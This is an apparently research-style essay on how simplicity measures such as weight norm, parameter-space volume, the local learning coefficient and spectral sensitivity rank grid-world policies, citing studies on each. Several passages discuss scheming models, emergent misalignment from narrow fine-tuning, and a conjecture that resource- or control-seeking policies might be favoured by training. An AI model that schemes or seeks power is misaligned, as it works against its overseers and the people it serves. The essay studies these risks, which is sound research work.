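Without loops, weight norm behaves more like circuit size. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Minimising a weighted L1 norm of such a network leads to a circuit that fits the data with at most roughly the square of the minimum number of gates. The theorem concerns approximations of continuous functions, so it applies to the grid only loosely. With walls, search takes about 100,000 gates, and the square of that, 10^10, is still far below the roughly 10^38 gates of the full table. B with a hundred patches takes about 25,000 gates, which is too close to search's 100,000 for a squared bound to separate them.

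Whether search takes extra bits of weights depends largely on whether the architecture can apply the same weights repeatedly. Chain of thought also allows this, and Shaw and colleagues note that a transformer that gets its computing time from chain of thought wouldn't need to share weights across layers to keep its description short.

### The shortest list of rules

Mingard's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, describes a small two-layer network in which weight norm has an exact meaning. Each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks for one combination of input bits, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off". Depending on the network, the output unit turns on either when any check succeeds or when none does.

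Logicians call a formula of this kind a disjunctive normal form (DNF). Its length is the total number of conditions across its combinations. Each non-zero first-layer weight corresponds to one condition, so the smallest first-layer norm of any network that computes a function equals the length of the function's shortest DNF.

Each combination in a DNF acts as a local rule, so in this architecture the minimum norm of any policy is the length of the shortest heuristic bundle that behaves the same way. Even B's comparison becomes a bundle, since the shortest DNF for checking whether one four-bit number is larger than another has 15 rules with 64 conditions in total.

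The length of the shortest DNF can be much larger than K. A short loop can compute parity (whether an odd number of bits are on), but the shortest DNF for the parity of k bits has k × 2^(k−1) conditions, which is 32 for four bits and 448 for seven.

Mingard trained these networks on 16 to 96 of the 128 possible seven-bit inputs, mainly with a random sampling method because ordinary SGD can't train weights with only three values. A greedy method closer to SGD gave similar learning curves. Adding weight decay of strength λ multiplies a function's probability by roughly e^(−λL), where L is the length of its shortest DNF. With weight decay, the network found the exact shortest DNF for the parity of four bits. Without it, the network could learn parities of up to four bits but did no better than chance on six or seven, even with more data.

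### Perfect networks that training moves away from

Training may never settle on a short, perfect solution, even when the network can represent it. Abudy and colleagues tested this by starting training from perfect solutions and checking which objectives preserved them.

The task was to predict the next symbol in each of six artificial languages. In one, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Another adds the same number of c's, and two consist of matched brackets, one with a single kind of bracket and the other with two. The last two are nested addition formulas and a fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language they took a small recurrent network whose predictions match the true probabilities at every step. They built the networks for the last two languages by hand. The others came from earlier searches, at least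 some of which used MDL, so it isn't surprising that MDL keeps those.

They then compared four objectives, all of which reward fitting the data. MDL also penalizes the number of bits needed to describe the network, with weights written as fractions. L1 and L2 instead penalize the corresponding norms of the weights, and the fourth objective has no penalty. A genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the better networks, searched from each starting point using 500 training strings. In the first experiment, it could change both weights and architecture. The numbers below are how far the resulting network's test loss was above the optimum.

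| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's then b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| a's, b's, then c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Addition formulas | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

(The negative figure is possible because the test set leaves out very long strings. The runs without a penalty had a size limit of three times the original network.)

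When the algorithm could change only the weights, MDL stayed within 0.8% of the optimum on every language. L1 and L2 did about as well on the two easiest languages, but on toy English L1 was 12.7% above the optimum and L2 was 39.3% above.

MDL didn't always keep the perfect network either. For two kinds of bracket, it replaced a 579-bit network with a 327-bit one whose slightly worse predictions added about 9 bits over the 500 training strings. The second experiment had found a 490-bit network that fitted exactly as well as the original. That network is 163 bits larger than the replacement, so at 9 bits per 500 strings, MDL would favour it only with over 9,000 training strings.

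Only the third experiment bears on SGD. Abudy and colleagues trained perfect or nearly perfect networks for three of the languages by gradient descent. They had to leave out MDL because a count of bits in fractions is not differentiable, so gradient descent can't minimize it.

| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | Bits of weights, before and after (no penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
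| a's then b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 274 → 5,524 |
| a's, b's, then c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 599 → 20,043 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% | 148 → 4,876 |

All three objectives made the predictions worse, and Abudy and colleagues conclude that the perfect solutions aren't even local optima under them. Without a penalty, though, the predictions got only very slightly worse. The weights took 20 to 33 times as many bits, and I guess this is mostly because tiny adjustments turn a short fraction into a long one. A code that allowed rounding would probably show much less growth. The L1 and L2 runs used only one penalty strength, which in most cases was strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data too.

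Shaw and colleagues got a starker result with a differentiable objective. They trained transformers to compute parity and tested them on inputs longer than those used in training.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits of weights | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit only | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |

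All three fitted the training data perfectly. The short solution existed and scored far better on the objective, but training from random weights ended with a description more than 3,000 times as long. In a simpler test, a similar failure was traced partly to the way the code groups weights, which collapsed into a single cluster early on. Another optimiser might avoid this. But the result shows that SGD won't necessarily produce a planner just because the shortest weights implement one, even when the developers explicitly train for short weights.

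### More data, a different preference

The bracket example suggests that the simplest acceptable solution changes with the size of the dataset. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned this into a prediction and tested it. In their model, a learner that uses N examples chooses the solution that minimises

model cost + N × extra bits per example

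The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data. If a crude rule takes 200 bits to specify and uses 0.5 extra bits per example, while a better one takes 5,000 bits and uses 0.1 extra, the better rule has the smaller total after 4,800 / 0.4 = 12,000 examples.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as below or above 5. Each image had three clues, of which the digit's shape was the real one. The digit's colour was easy to use but correlated with the right answer only in some settings. A small watermark was highly informative, but the network had to memorise many patterns to use it.

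For each clue, Marty and colleagues shuffled everything else in the images and computed the prequential description length of a network trained on that clue alone. They used these description lengths to predict the dataset size at which a network with several clues available would switch from one to another. Then they trained networks on datasets of different sizes and checked which clue they relied on by shuffling one clue at a time and recording how much accuracy fell.

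The networks used colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. In the other scenario they used shape first and moved to the watermark as data increased, so more data made them less robust. Making the colour less reliable reduced the amount of data at which they switched to shape, and adding more watermark patterns increased the amount at which they switched to the watermark. Across all configurations, predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually because they can use two clues at once, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

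This avoids most of the circularity of prequential scores, because Marty and colleagues measured how easy each clue was to learn separately in one set of training runs, then used those measurements to predict the outcome of competition between the clues in another set. But they did not measure the bits in the weights, and the clues are image features, with no goals or planning involved.

The formula does give a useful prediction for A and B. Suppose the target is outside the top-left corner in 2% of training placements, the same proportion as the randomly placed coins that changed the CoinRun agents' behaviour. A then makes a different move from B in about 1.1% of the examples, and correcting these moves takes about 0.1 bits per example, averaged over all examples. B's weights take 135 bits more than A's, so B becomes the better choice after about 1,300 examples. If the target is always in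 the corner, A needs no corrections, and B never becomes the better choice however much data there is.

### Is a broad disposition cheaper than a narrow one?

Work on fine-tuned language models comes closer to the kinds of dispositions that matter for AI risk. If developers fine-tune a well-behaved model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, it often starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

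The training data fit both a narrow rule, "give bad financial advice", and a broad one, "give bad advice". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Soligo and colleagues showed the broad solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability. Both properties are relevant to description length, because a solution that fits the data with a smaller change to the weights has a lower norm, and one that survives disturbance needs less precision. One natural explanation is that the narrow rule is the broad one plus a condition, which also has to be stored.

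Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions in another way. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which might have led training to different solutions. They then looked for pairs of runs where one had both a lower training loss and clearly better behaviour on other topics. The differences they found were small and shrank as they evaluated more answers. In most of their experiments, misalignment on other topics increased as the training loss fell. This is consistent with the broad solution needing a smaller weight norm than a narrow one, but they didn't measure weight norms, so it remains untested here.

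The broad disposition may be less unified than its name suggests. In the same study, some questions drew far worse answers than others. The model's internal activations before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of this variation, as one would expect if bad behaviour spreads further to prompts that resemble the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied. The models' apparent recovery after only a few good examples depended largely on the lengths of the answers in the training data.

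Even if the broad solution reliably takes fewer bits, we can conclude little about goals from that. A model can give bad advice on every topic without representing an aim or searching for ways to achieve it, so neither solution is a maximizer like C. Fine-tuning also starts from a model pretrained on a lot of text about malicious and careless people. It may take few bits to switch on something that pretraining already stored, and the same behaviour could take far more bits in a network trained from scratch.

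The comparison is between a rule and the same rule with an exception. A schemer's behaviour has such an exception, so evidence that exceptions require extra weights would give some support to Carlsmith's suspicion that scheming requires them too.

### The five policies in weights

The table gives the approximate number of non-zero weights in each network described above. The estimate for D assumes three weights per gate of the table circuit.

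| Policy | Plain network | Weights shared across cells and layers |
|---|---|---|
| A, go to the corner | 3 | 3 |
| B, compare coordinates | 12 | 12 |
| C, search on the open grid | about 17,000 | a few dozen |
| C, search with walls | about 100,000 | a few dozen |
| D, table for the open grid | up to about 21,000 | little or no saving |
| D, table with walls | about 10^38 | little or no saving |

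A and B need the fewest bits of weights, both in plain networks and in networks that share weights. On the open grid, C and D are too close to rank in a plain network, but C needs far fewer bits than D when the network shares weights, because D's table has no repetition to exploit. With walls, C needs fewer bits than the full table in both kinds of network. But in a plain network, we could add hundreds of patches to B before it had as many weights as C, so bundles of good heuristics do well in plain networks, as they did when we counted gates.

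E's rank also depends on whether the network shares weights. In a plain network, the 17,500 gates that select one of 1,024 objects become perhaps 50,000 weights. A transformer can compare the instruction with every object using the same few weights, which makes E only slightly longer than a policy with a fixed target. A schemer can use the same mechanism. Carlsmith thinks it could save at most about 50 parameters, which is far too few for any of the proxies to detect in a large network.

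## Which policies occupy the most parameter space?

A count of the bits in one set of weights leaves out how many other sets of weights would produce the same policy. SGD starts from random weights and moves through a space with one dimension for each weight. If some policy fills a large part of that space, SGD may be more likely to run into it. (Whether SGD finds policies in proportion to their volume is an empirical question, which I leave for later.)

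The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function f the network computes with those weights. P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f.

A single unit with two binary inputs is small enough to work out by hand. It adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. There are 16 functions of two bits. If we draw both weights and the constant from the same bell curve centred on zero, "always output 1" and "always output 0" each have a probability of 27.7%. "Output 1 if both inputs are 1" has a probability of 1.5%. "Output 1 if the inputs differ" has a probability of zero, because no setting of the three numbers computes it.

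### Why frequent functions are simple

Suppose we have a description of a network. We can then list all its weight settings, rounded to some finite precision, work out which function each one computes, and give the most frequent functions the shortest code words. A function with probability P(f) gets a code word of about log2(1/P(f)) bits. The code word and the description of the network together specify f, so K(f) can't be much larger than log2(1/P(f)). Turning this around gives an upper bound on the probability. With a computable estimate K̃ in place of K, it becomes

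P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f)+b)

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. Researchers often call this the Levin bound, after a similar theorem of Levin's about universal computers.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) applied the bound to neural networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The bound is useful only if the network takes far fewer bits to describe than a typical function. This holds because the network's description grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, n, while a typical function of n bits takes about 2^n bits to describe.

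They tested it on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. There are 2^128 possible functions from seven bits to one, or about 3 × 10^38, and they checked that the network could express almost all of them. They then drew 10^8 random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. They estimated complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the distinct patterns needed to build up the list of 128 outputs. Every function that appeared frequently had low complexity. The size of the smallest Boolean expression for a function, which is closer to circuit size, also correlated with the function's probability.

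This experiment is the historical basis for the claim that simple functions fill most of parameter space. In a larger sample of 10^10 parameter settings, the r-th most frequent function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r). On that curve, the most frequent function turns up about once in 89 draws, whereas it would turn up once in 3 × 10^38 draws if all functions were equally likely. Valle Pérez and colleagues infer that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated, because 10^10 draws provide almost no information about functions much rarer than one in 10^10.

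### Simple functions with almost no volume

The bound implies that a function with a large volume must be simple, but a simple function can still have a tiny volume or none. For example, "output 1 if the inputs differ" has no volume in the single unit.

A universal computer also has a lower bound, because the shortest program alone gives an output x a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)). This argument fails for a network with a fixed number of layers, which can't run arbitrary programs. A very short program can copy a string of bits, but a plain network has to learn each output bit separately. If we train it only on odd numbers, the last bit is always 1, and nothing in the network connects that output to the copying rule that works for the other bits.

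Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found many simple but improbable outputs in all four systems they examined, which included predicted shapes of RNA molecules and a finite state transducer, a very simple kind of computer. They also tested how well complexity predicts which of two outputs is more probable. For pairs that the transducer produced from random inputs, the simpler output was more probable 79% of the time, counting ties in complexity as coin flips. When pairs were instead drawn from the list of possible outputs, with each output equally likely to be chosen, the figure fell to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing a maximizer with an instruction-follower seems more like the 63% case, because people pick those policies out of interest, not because random weights produced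 them.

A sceptic might call the bound nearly vacuous, because it would hold even for a network that could compute only constant functions, which are all simple. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that networks can discover any simple rule behind their data.

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) gives the usual reply. It shows that outputs whose probability is at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), ignoring constants. For Δ = 10 that is 0.2%. Most random draws therefore land on functions about as probable as their complexity allows. This roughly held in tests on several systems, including a two-layer neural network.

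I think this answers only part of the worry, because a network limited to constant functions would pass the same test. The seven-input experiment is a better answer, since that network could express almost every function and still mostly produced simple ones. Neither result gives a lower bound on the volume of any particular function, so although C has a program of about 300 bits, we can't conclude that its volume is about 2^(−300).

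The bound is more informative about D. A flawless table without a pattern has a K of about 12,100 bits, so if a is close to 1 and b is small, its volume is at most about 2^(−12,100).

B and C have the same P(f) on the open grid, but the weight settings that produce their moves can use either algorithm. In a plain network, B's comparison needs 12 non-zero weights and C's search needs about 17,000. If every weight that an algorithm relies on halved its volume, settings that compare coordinates would outnumber settings that search by about 2^17,000 to 1. The factor of one half is invented, and the estimate ignores the need to keep all the other weights from interfering. Even so, a random plain network that made B's moves would almost certainly not be searching. In a network that shares weights across cells and layers, search needs only a few dozen weights, so the odds would be far less extreme.

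### How fast the volume shrinks

Nobody will ever draw a good language model at random, so we can't measure P(f) by sampling in the networks that matter. An alternative is to start from a trained network and examine the weights around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose regret is at most ε above the network's own. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Halving the tolerance ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so each halving costs λ bits.

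Suppose moving a weight by a distance w from its trained value adds w² to the regret. Then w can be at most √ε in either direction, so the weight contributes 1/2 to λ. If the move adds w⁴ instead, the weight contributes 1/4, and if it has no effect, the weight contributes nothing. λ is half the number of weights in a model with no redundancy, and is usually much smaller than that in neural networks.

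The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with this kind of redundancy. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution over all weight settings and updates it as data arrive. Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where the data are trajectories, or records of individual attempts at the task.

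After n trajectories, the learner multiplies the prior probability of a setting with regret G by roughly e^(−nG). Near a good solution, the settings within about 1/n of its regret keep most of their probability, and their volume is about n^(−λ). The whole region therefore gets a probability proportional to e^(−nG) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy

F ≈ nG + λ log n

and the learner concentrates on the region where F is lowest. The regret term grows faster with n than the complexity term, so a simple policy with high regret can win early and lose later.

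We can work out when the switch happens. Suppose policy 1 is simpler and policy 2 has lower regret. Their free energies are equal when

nG₁ + λ₁ log n = nG₂ + λ₂ log n

Writing ΔG for G₁ − G₂ and Δλ for λ₂ − λ₁, the switching point n* satisfies

n*/log n* = Δλ/ΔG

### From the corner to the target

Elliott and colleagues tested these ideas on the open 11 by 11 grid. They simplified a task from Abdel Sadek and colleagues in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The target could be in any cell with probability α, and was otherwise in the corner. An agent that reached the target on move T earned γ^(T−1), where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so shorter routes earned more.

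The agent was a convolutional network that received the grid as an image. It had roughly 200,000 weights, calculated from its published architecture. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, using 9,600 trajectories for each update.

With α = 0, the agents learned to go to the corner regardless of where the target was, much like A. At intermediate values of α, regret usually stayed at one level for a long time during training, then dropped quickly to another. Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC at several points within each phase for 25 models trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

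| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go up or left with equal probability, whatever the observation | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2b | Head for the corner, passing through the target if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Take a shortest route to the target | 328.7 | 85.2 |

All of these values are tiny compared with the nearly 100,000 that a model with this many weights and no redundancy would have. The LLC rose sharply at each transition while regret fell, as the theory predicts. But with α = 0.6 or 0.7 and γ = 0.99, agents went straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

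Two checks make the result more convincing. To see whether the LLC was only measuring regret, Elliott and colleagues tested for a linear relationship between the two and rejected it. They also tracked the L2 norm of the weights, which rose steadily throughout training, with no steps at the transitions. In this experiment at least, the LLC reflected changes in behaviour that the weight norm did not.

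The order of the phases is weaker evidence for a simplicity bias. The target is in the corner at least 40% of the time here, and moving up or left is then always correct. When the target could be anywhere, moving up or left is correct about as often as moving down or right. A learner that picked up the most frequently rewarded moves first would therefore go through similar phases, even without a preference for large volumes.

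### Does the formula predict the timing?

The LLCs of phases 2b and 3 differ by about 202. If, for illustration, their regrets differ by 0.01, then n*/log n* is about 20,200 and n* is about 250,000 trajectories. With fewer trajectories than that, the Bayesian learner puts more posterior probability on the corner-seeking policy, even though the target-seeking one gets more reward.

A regret difference of 0.01 would arise if only about 1.6% of the trajectories had a uniformly placed target. With α = 0.6, a perfect phase 2b policy's regret is about 0.37 higher than a phase 3 policy's, because it reaches a uniformly placed target in only 4,235 of the 14,520 placements. The switching point is then about 4,600 trajectories, less than half the number the agents saw before their first update. In the run that Elliott and colleagues describe in detail, the agent still wasn't seeking the target after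 2,000 updates, or about 19 million trajectories.

Elliott and colleagues draw only qualitative predictions from their theory and don't claim to predict the timing, because the theory describes a Bayesian learner and not SGD. But one of their results is awkward even qualitatively. They note that a larger α gives agents more reason to leave phase 1, so other things equal the transition to phase 2b should come sooner. In their fit to the data it came later, after about 850 updates with α = 0.4 and about 1,060 with α = 0.7 (for γ = 0.98). A smaller γ also gives agents more reason to leave, and it did make the transition come sooner.

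In the November 2026 version of the paper, the theorem's formula also requires an extra condition on the variance of the regret estimates when a policy isn't optimal. This requirement applies to Phases 1 and 2b, so somebody would have to verify the condition for both.

The formula may still suggest ways to prevent goal misgeneralization, because developers can change ΔG. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels on which the current policy has high regret, and they prove that a policy near-optimal against the worst possible choice of levels can't misgeneralize on any of them. If the corner-seeking policy missed the target on every training level, ΔG would be about 0.88, and the switching point in the illustration would fall from 250,000 trajectories to about 1,700.

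### What the LLC can't tell apart

Elliott and colleagues defined the phases by behaviour and didn't look for a planner inside the network. Phase 3 includes any policy that always takes a shortest route. B, C and every flawless version of D qualify, as do policies that choose at random between two equally good moves.

This follows from measuring volume by regret. If a small change to the weights turns B into a slightly different flawless policy, regret stays at zero, so that change adds nothing to the LLC. But P(f) counts only the weights that compute one exact function. The 12,100 placements with two good moves therefore make each flawless table extremely improbable, but they don't raise the LLC of a network that takes shortest routes. A patternless D still has to get its moves right everywhere without a shared rule, and nobody has measured the LLC of such a network.

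The LLC also depends on more than the policy, since it fell late in phase 3 while behaviour barely changed. SGD was presumably drifting towards parameter settings with more nearly equivalent settings nearby. To give B a single score, we would need the lowest LLC of any network that implements it, and training isn't guaranteed to find that network.

These problems are worse for the comparison between schemers and instruction-followers. Measuring volume could in principle settle the counting arguments, but on Carlsmith's estimate a schemer needs at most about 50 fewer parameters. At 1/2 per parameter, that would lower the LLC by at most 25, while the LLC estimates for phase 3 had a standard deviation of 85 between and within runs of one small network.

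### Compression and tolerance of errors

Weights with more room around them tolerate coarser rounding, so the LLC should predict how far we can compress a network. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, made this precise. They proved that for some two-part code, the cost of not knowing the true distribution in advance is λ log n to leading order, where n is now the number of data points. They also argue, less formally, that storing a network's weights to within a loss tolerance ε takes about

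λ × log2(1/ε)

bits in total. For the grid agents, with regret in place of loss and a tolerance of 0.01, that comes to about 190 bits in phase 1, 840 in phase 2b and 2,200 in phase 3. The hand-built network for B took about 180 bits, although it had the advantage of receiving coordinates instead of an image. So if the formula is even roughly right, SGD's target-seeking networks are far from the shortest ones.

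Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on open language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion weights. At different stages of training, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss had risen by 0.5, and compared the number of values at that point with the estimated LLC. This number rose linearly with the LLC over a large range of training steps, with an R² of 0.98.

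The fit is close, but both quantities increased during training, so we would expect some correlation. The true LLC of a large transformer is also unknown. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the sampling method's settings and probably differ from the true values. They regard compressibility as an independent check that the estimates capture something real, which seems fair.

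A program's LLC depends on its tolerance to errors as well as the length of its description. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote both the grid study and the compression study, has argued that a program has a lower LLC if it tolerates errors while it runs. He considers a universal machine that misreads one particular symbol of its program with a small probability ε each time it reads it. If a single misreading can spoil the answer, the loss grows like ε², and the symbol contributes 1/2 to the LLC. If the program still gives the right answer after any s misreadings of that symbol, the loss grows like ε^(s+2) or more slowly near zero, and the symbol contributes at most 1/(s+2).

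A longer program can therefore have a lower LLC. Suppose C's 300 bits each contribute 1/2, for a total of 150. Adding 50 bits of code that repeats the search and takes a majority vote might protect each of the original 300 bits against one misreading. If the contributions add up, the total is then at most 300/3 + 50/2 = 125. The new program is simpler by this measure, but program length and the speed prior would rank it as more complex because it is longer and slower.

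Nobody knows whether SGD has a similar preference for error correction in neural networks. Murfet suggests that an agent might also get some protection from errors by controlling its environment, which could link a low LLC to goal-directed behaviour. B has a modest version of this protection. If it makes one wrong move in the open, it compares coordinates again and loses only two moves, or about 4% of its reward with γ = 0.98. But the expected loss still grows in proportion to the chance of a wrong move, so recovering this way doesn't raise the exponent as a majority vote does.

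### Could seeking resources be the simpler policy?

Elliott and colleagues conjecture that simplicity in this sense could favour agents that seek resources. Suppose developers train an agent in many environments. The optimal policy recognizes each environment and does whatever works best there. But gathering resources or gaining control may be useful in most of them, and a network might represent that one pattern more simply than many tailored policies. The Bayesian learner could then select the resource-seeking policy even if it earns less reward than the optimal one.

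The free-energy formula shows how much less. The simpler policy wins as long as

Δλ > (n/log n) × ΔG

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 environments, a tailored policy for each adds 20 to the LLC, and a general resource-seeking policy has an LLC of 2,000. Then Δλ is 18,000. After 100 million trajectories, the resource-seeking policy is still favored if its regret is at most about 0.003 higher than that of the tailored policies, so it would have to be nearly optimal. The allowable gap would be larger with fewer training trajectories or more environments.

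The conjecture resembles the compression argument for search and has the same weakness, because the alternative it has to beat may be a few shared heuristics with some patches. A resource-seeking agent also has to work out what counts as a resource in each environment and how to use it, which could offset much of the saving. The grid contains no resources, so the experiment doesn't test any of this. One test would be to add an object that helps with many tasks and compare the LLCs of agents that collect it first with those of agents that go straight for each target.

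## How do spectral measures rank policies?

Under spectral measures, a policy is simple if its move rarely changes when we slightly change its input. We can test this in a large network, even though we can't count the weight settings that implement the policy.

### Waves, products and flips

For numerical inputs, the usual tool is the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves capture gradual trends, and high-frequency waves capture sudden jumps. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) scores a function by the average frequency of its waves, weighted by their size.

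Functions of bits have no waves, but products of bits play the same role. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, every function of n bits is a unique sum of such products. For example, the function that outputs +1 if both of its bits are +1, and −1 otherwise, is

−½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂

The degree of a function is the number of bits in its largest product, which is 2 here. Its sensitivity at one input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, and its average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a standard formula that connects the two:

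average sensitivity = sum over all products of (coefficient)² × (number of bits in the product)

In the example, each single bit contributes ¼ and the pair contributes ½, for a total of 1. Average sensitivity is therefore a weighted average of the sizes of the products, while degree is the largest size. A function whose only large product has a tiny coefficient has a high degree but can have a very low average sensitivity.

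### Why slow waves come first

When SGD corrects a network's output for one input, it changes weights that also affect the outputs for other inputs. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a correction at one input moves the output at another. In most networks, the outputs for similar inputs move together. If the error is a slow wave across the inputs, the errors at neighbouring inputs have the same sign, so the corrections reinforce each other. If it is a fast wave, the errors alternate in sign and the corrections mostly cancel.

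To make this exact, we can split the error into the kernel's eigenfunctions, patterns that keep their shape during training and shrink at their own rates. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) works this out for a very simple network. After n steps of size ε, the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ is

(1 − 2ελ)ⁿ

times what it was at the start. The equations for this network imply that λ falls with roughly the fourth power of the frequency, so a wave that oscillates twice as fast takes about 16 times as many steps to learn. Other networks have different rates. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), the existing proofs of spectral bias cover very wide two-layer networks, at first only with uniformly distributed inputs and later with uneven ones.

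In an early experiment, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network on 200 points from a sum of ten waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Random changes to the trained weights degraded the high frequencies much sooner than the low ones. They also trained a network on handwritten digits with high-frequency noise added to the labels. Its error on clean labels fell early, before it had learned the noise, and then rose.

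*The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes a network that was slow to pick up high-frequency components but eventually learned them because they counted for more in the loss. In reinforcement learning, we should therefore expect SGD to learn a sharp distinction late, unless a lot of reward depends on it.

### Parity

Parity (whether an odd number of bits are on) is among the simplest functions by program length, since it takes one line of code. As a circuit, it takes n − 1 exclusive-or gates. But its degree and average sensitivity, the two spectral measures, are both n, the highest possible, because in the notation above parity is a single product of all n bits (up to its sign).

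Here are three functions of 101 bits, all of which have very short programs.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority (are most bits on?) | about 8 | 101 |
| Parity | 101 | 101 |

Majority has a low average sensitivity because flipping one input bit changes the output only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. Its degree is as high as parity's, although transformers learn majority far more easily.

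Hahn and Rofin explain why transformers struggle with parity. They proved that a transformer whose output is sensitive to many input bits must be brittle when inputs are long, meaning that tiny random changes to its weights substantially change what it computes. They also trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Brittleness rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for majority and for copying the first bit.

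The problem goes away if the transformer can write down the running parity after every bit, because each step then depends on only two bits. When it did this, brittleness stayed low even with inputs of about 300 bits. Chain of thought can therefore turn one very sensitive function into a series of insensitive steps. This should help a planner that writes out its search as much as it helps with parity.

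Functions like parity are also rare among random networks. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) found that the output of a typical random network changes only after about a third of the input bits are flipped at random, whereas parity changes after a single flip.

### Scoring the grid policies

The open grid has 52,360 pairs of placements that differ only by a one-cell shift of the agent or the target. We can count how often the policy's move differs within a pair.

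| Policy | Pairs with different moves |
|---|---|
| A, go to the corner | 2.5% |
| B, compare coordinates (and C, which makes the same moves) | 8.4% |
| D, a flawless table without a pattern | about 46% |
| A table of random moves | about 75% |

A changes its move only between the top row and the row below it. B changes its move only when the agent and target start or stop sharing a row. D keeps switching moves because it chooses arbitrarily wherever two moves are equally good.

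This is the same order as for program length, but the two measures can disagree. Suppose the grid is coloured like a chessboard, and a staircase policy goes up from dark squares and left from light ones until it reaches an edge, then follows the edge to the corner. It takes a shortest route to the corner, so it earns the same reward as A when the target is always there. Its program is only slightly longer than A's, but its move differs in 43% of pairs, almost as many as D's. If spectral bias governs what SGD finds, training should produce A much more often than the staircase, which program length gives little reason to expect.

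These scores assume that the network receives coordinates as numbers. If it receives them in binary, the staircase only has to compare the last bits of the row and column, so its degree is 2 away from the edges. A spectral score therefore depends on how the input is encoded as well as on the policy, much as program length depends on the choice of language.

Walls make good planning spectrally complex. Suppose the only free cells are the 40 around the edge of the grid, the agent is in the middle of the top row, and the target is 19 moves away in one direction and 21 in the other. C takes the shorter route, but a new wall in any of the 18 cells along it, however distant, makes C go the other way. Its sensitivity in this layout is therefore at least 18. Its degree is also at least 18, because with everything else fixed, C takes the shorter route only if all 18 cells are free.

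B ignores walls, and B with patches reads at most the four cells next to the agent. Bundles like these are spectrally much simpler than search. C's average sensitivity could still be low if most layouts have only a few scattered walls, because a single distant wall then seldom blocks every good route. A network with a spectral bias might learn an approximation that works on those layouts but fails in long corridors. Good average performance would then be weak evidence that the network had learned to search.

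### Smooth values, jagged moves

Many reinforcement-learning methods train a network to predict future reward from each state. This prediction is the value function, and the agent picks the action that leads to the highest value. A spectral bias would then affect the agent's actions only through its effect on the values.

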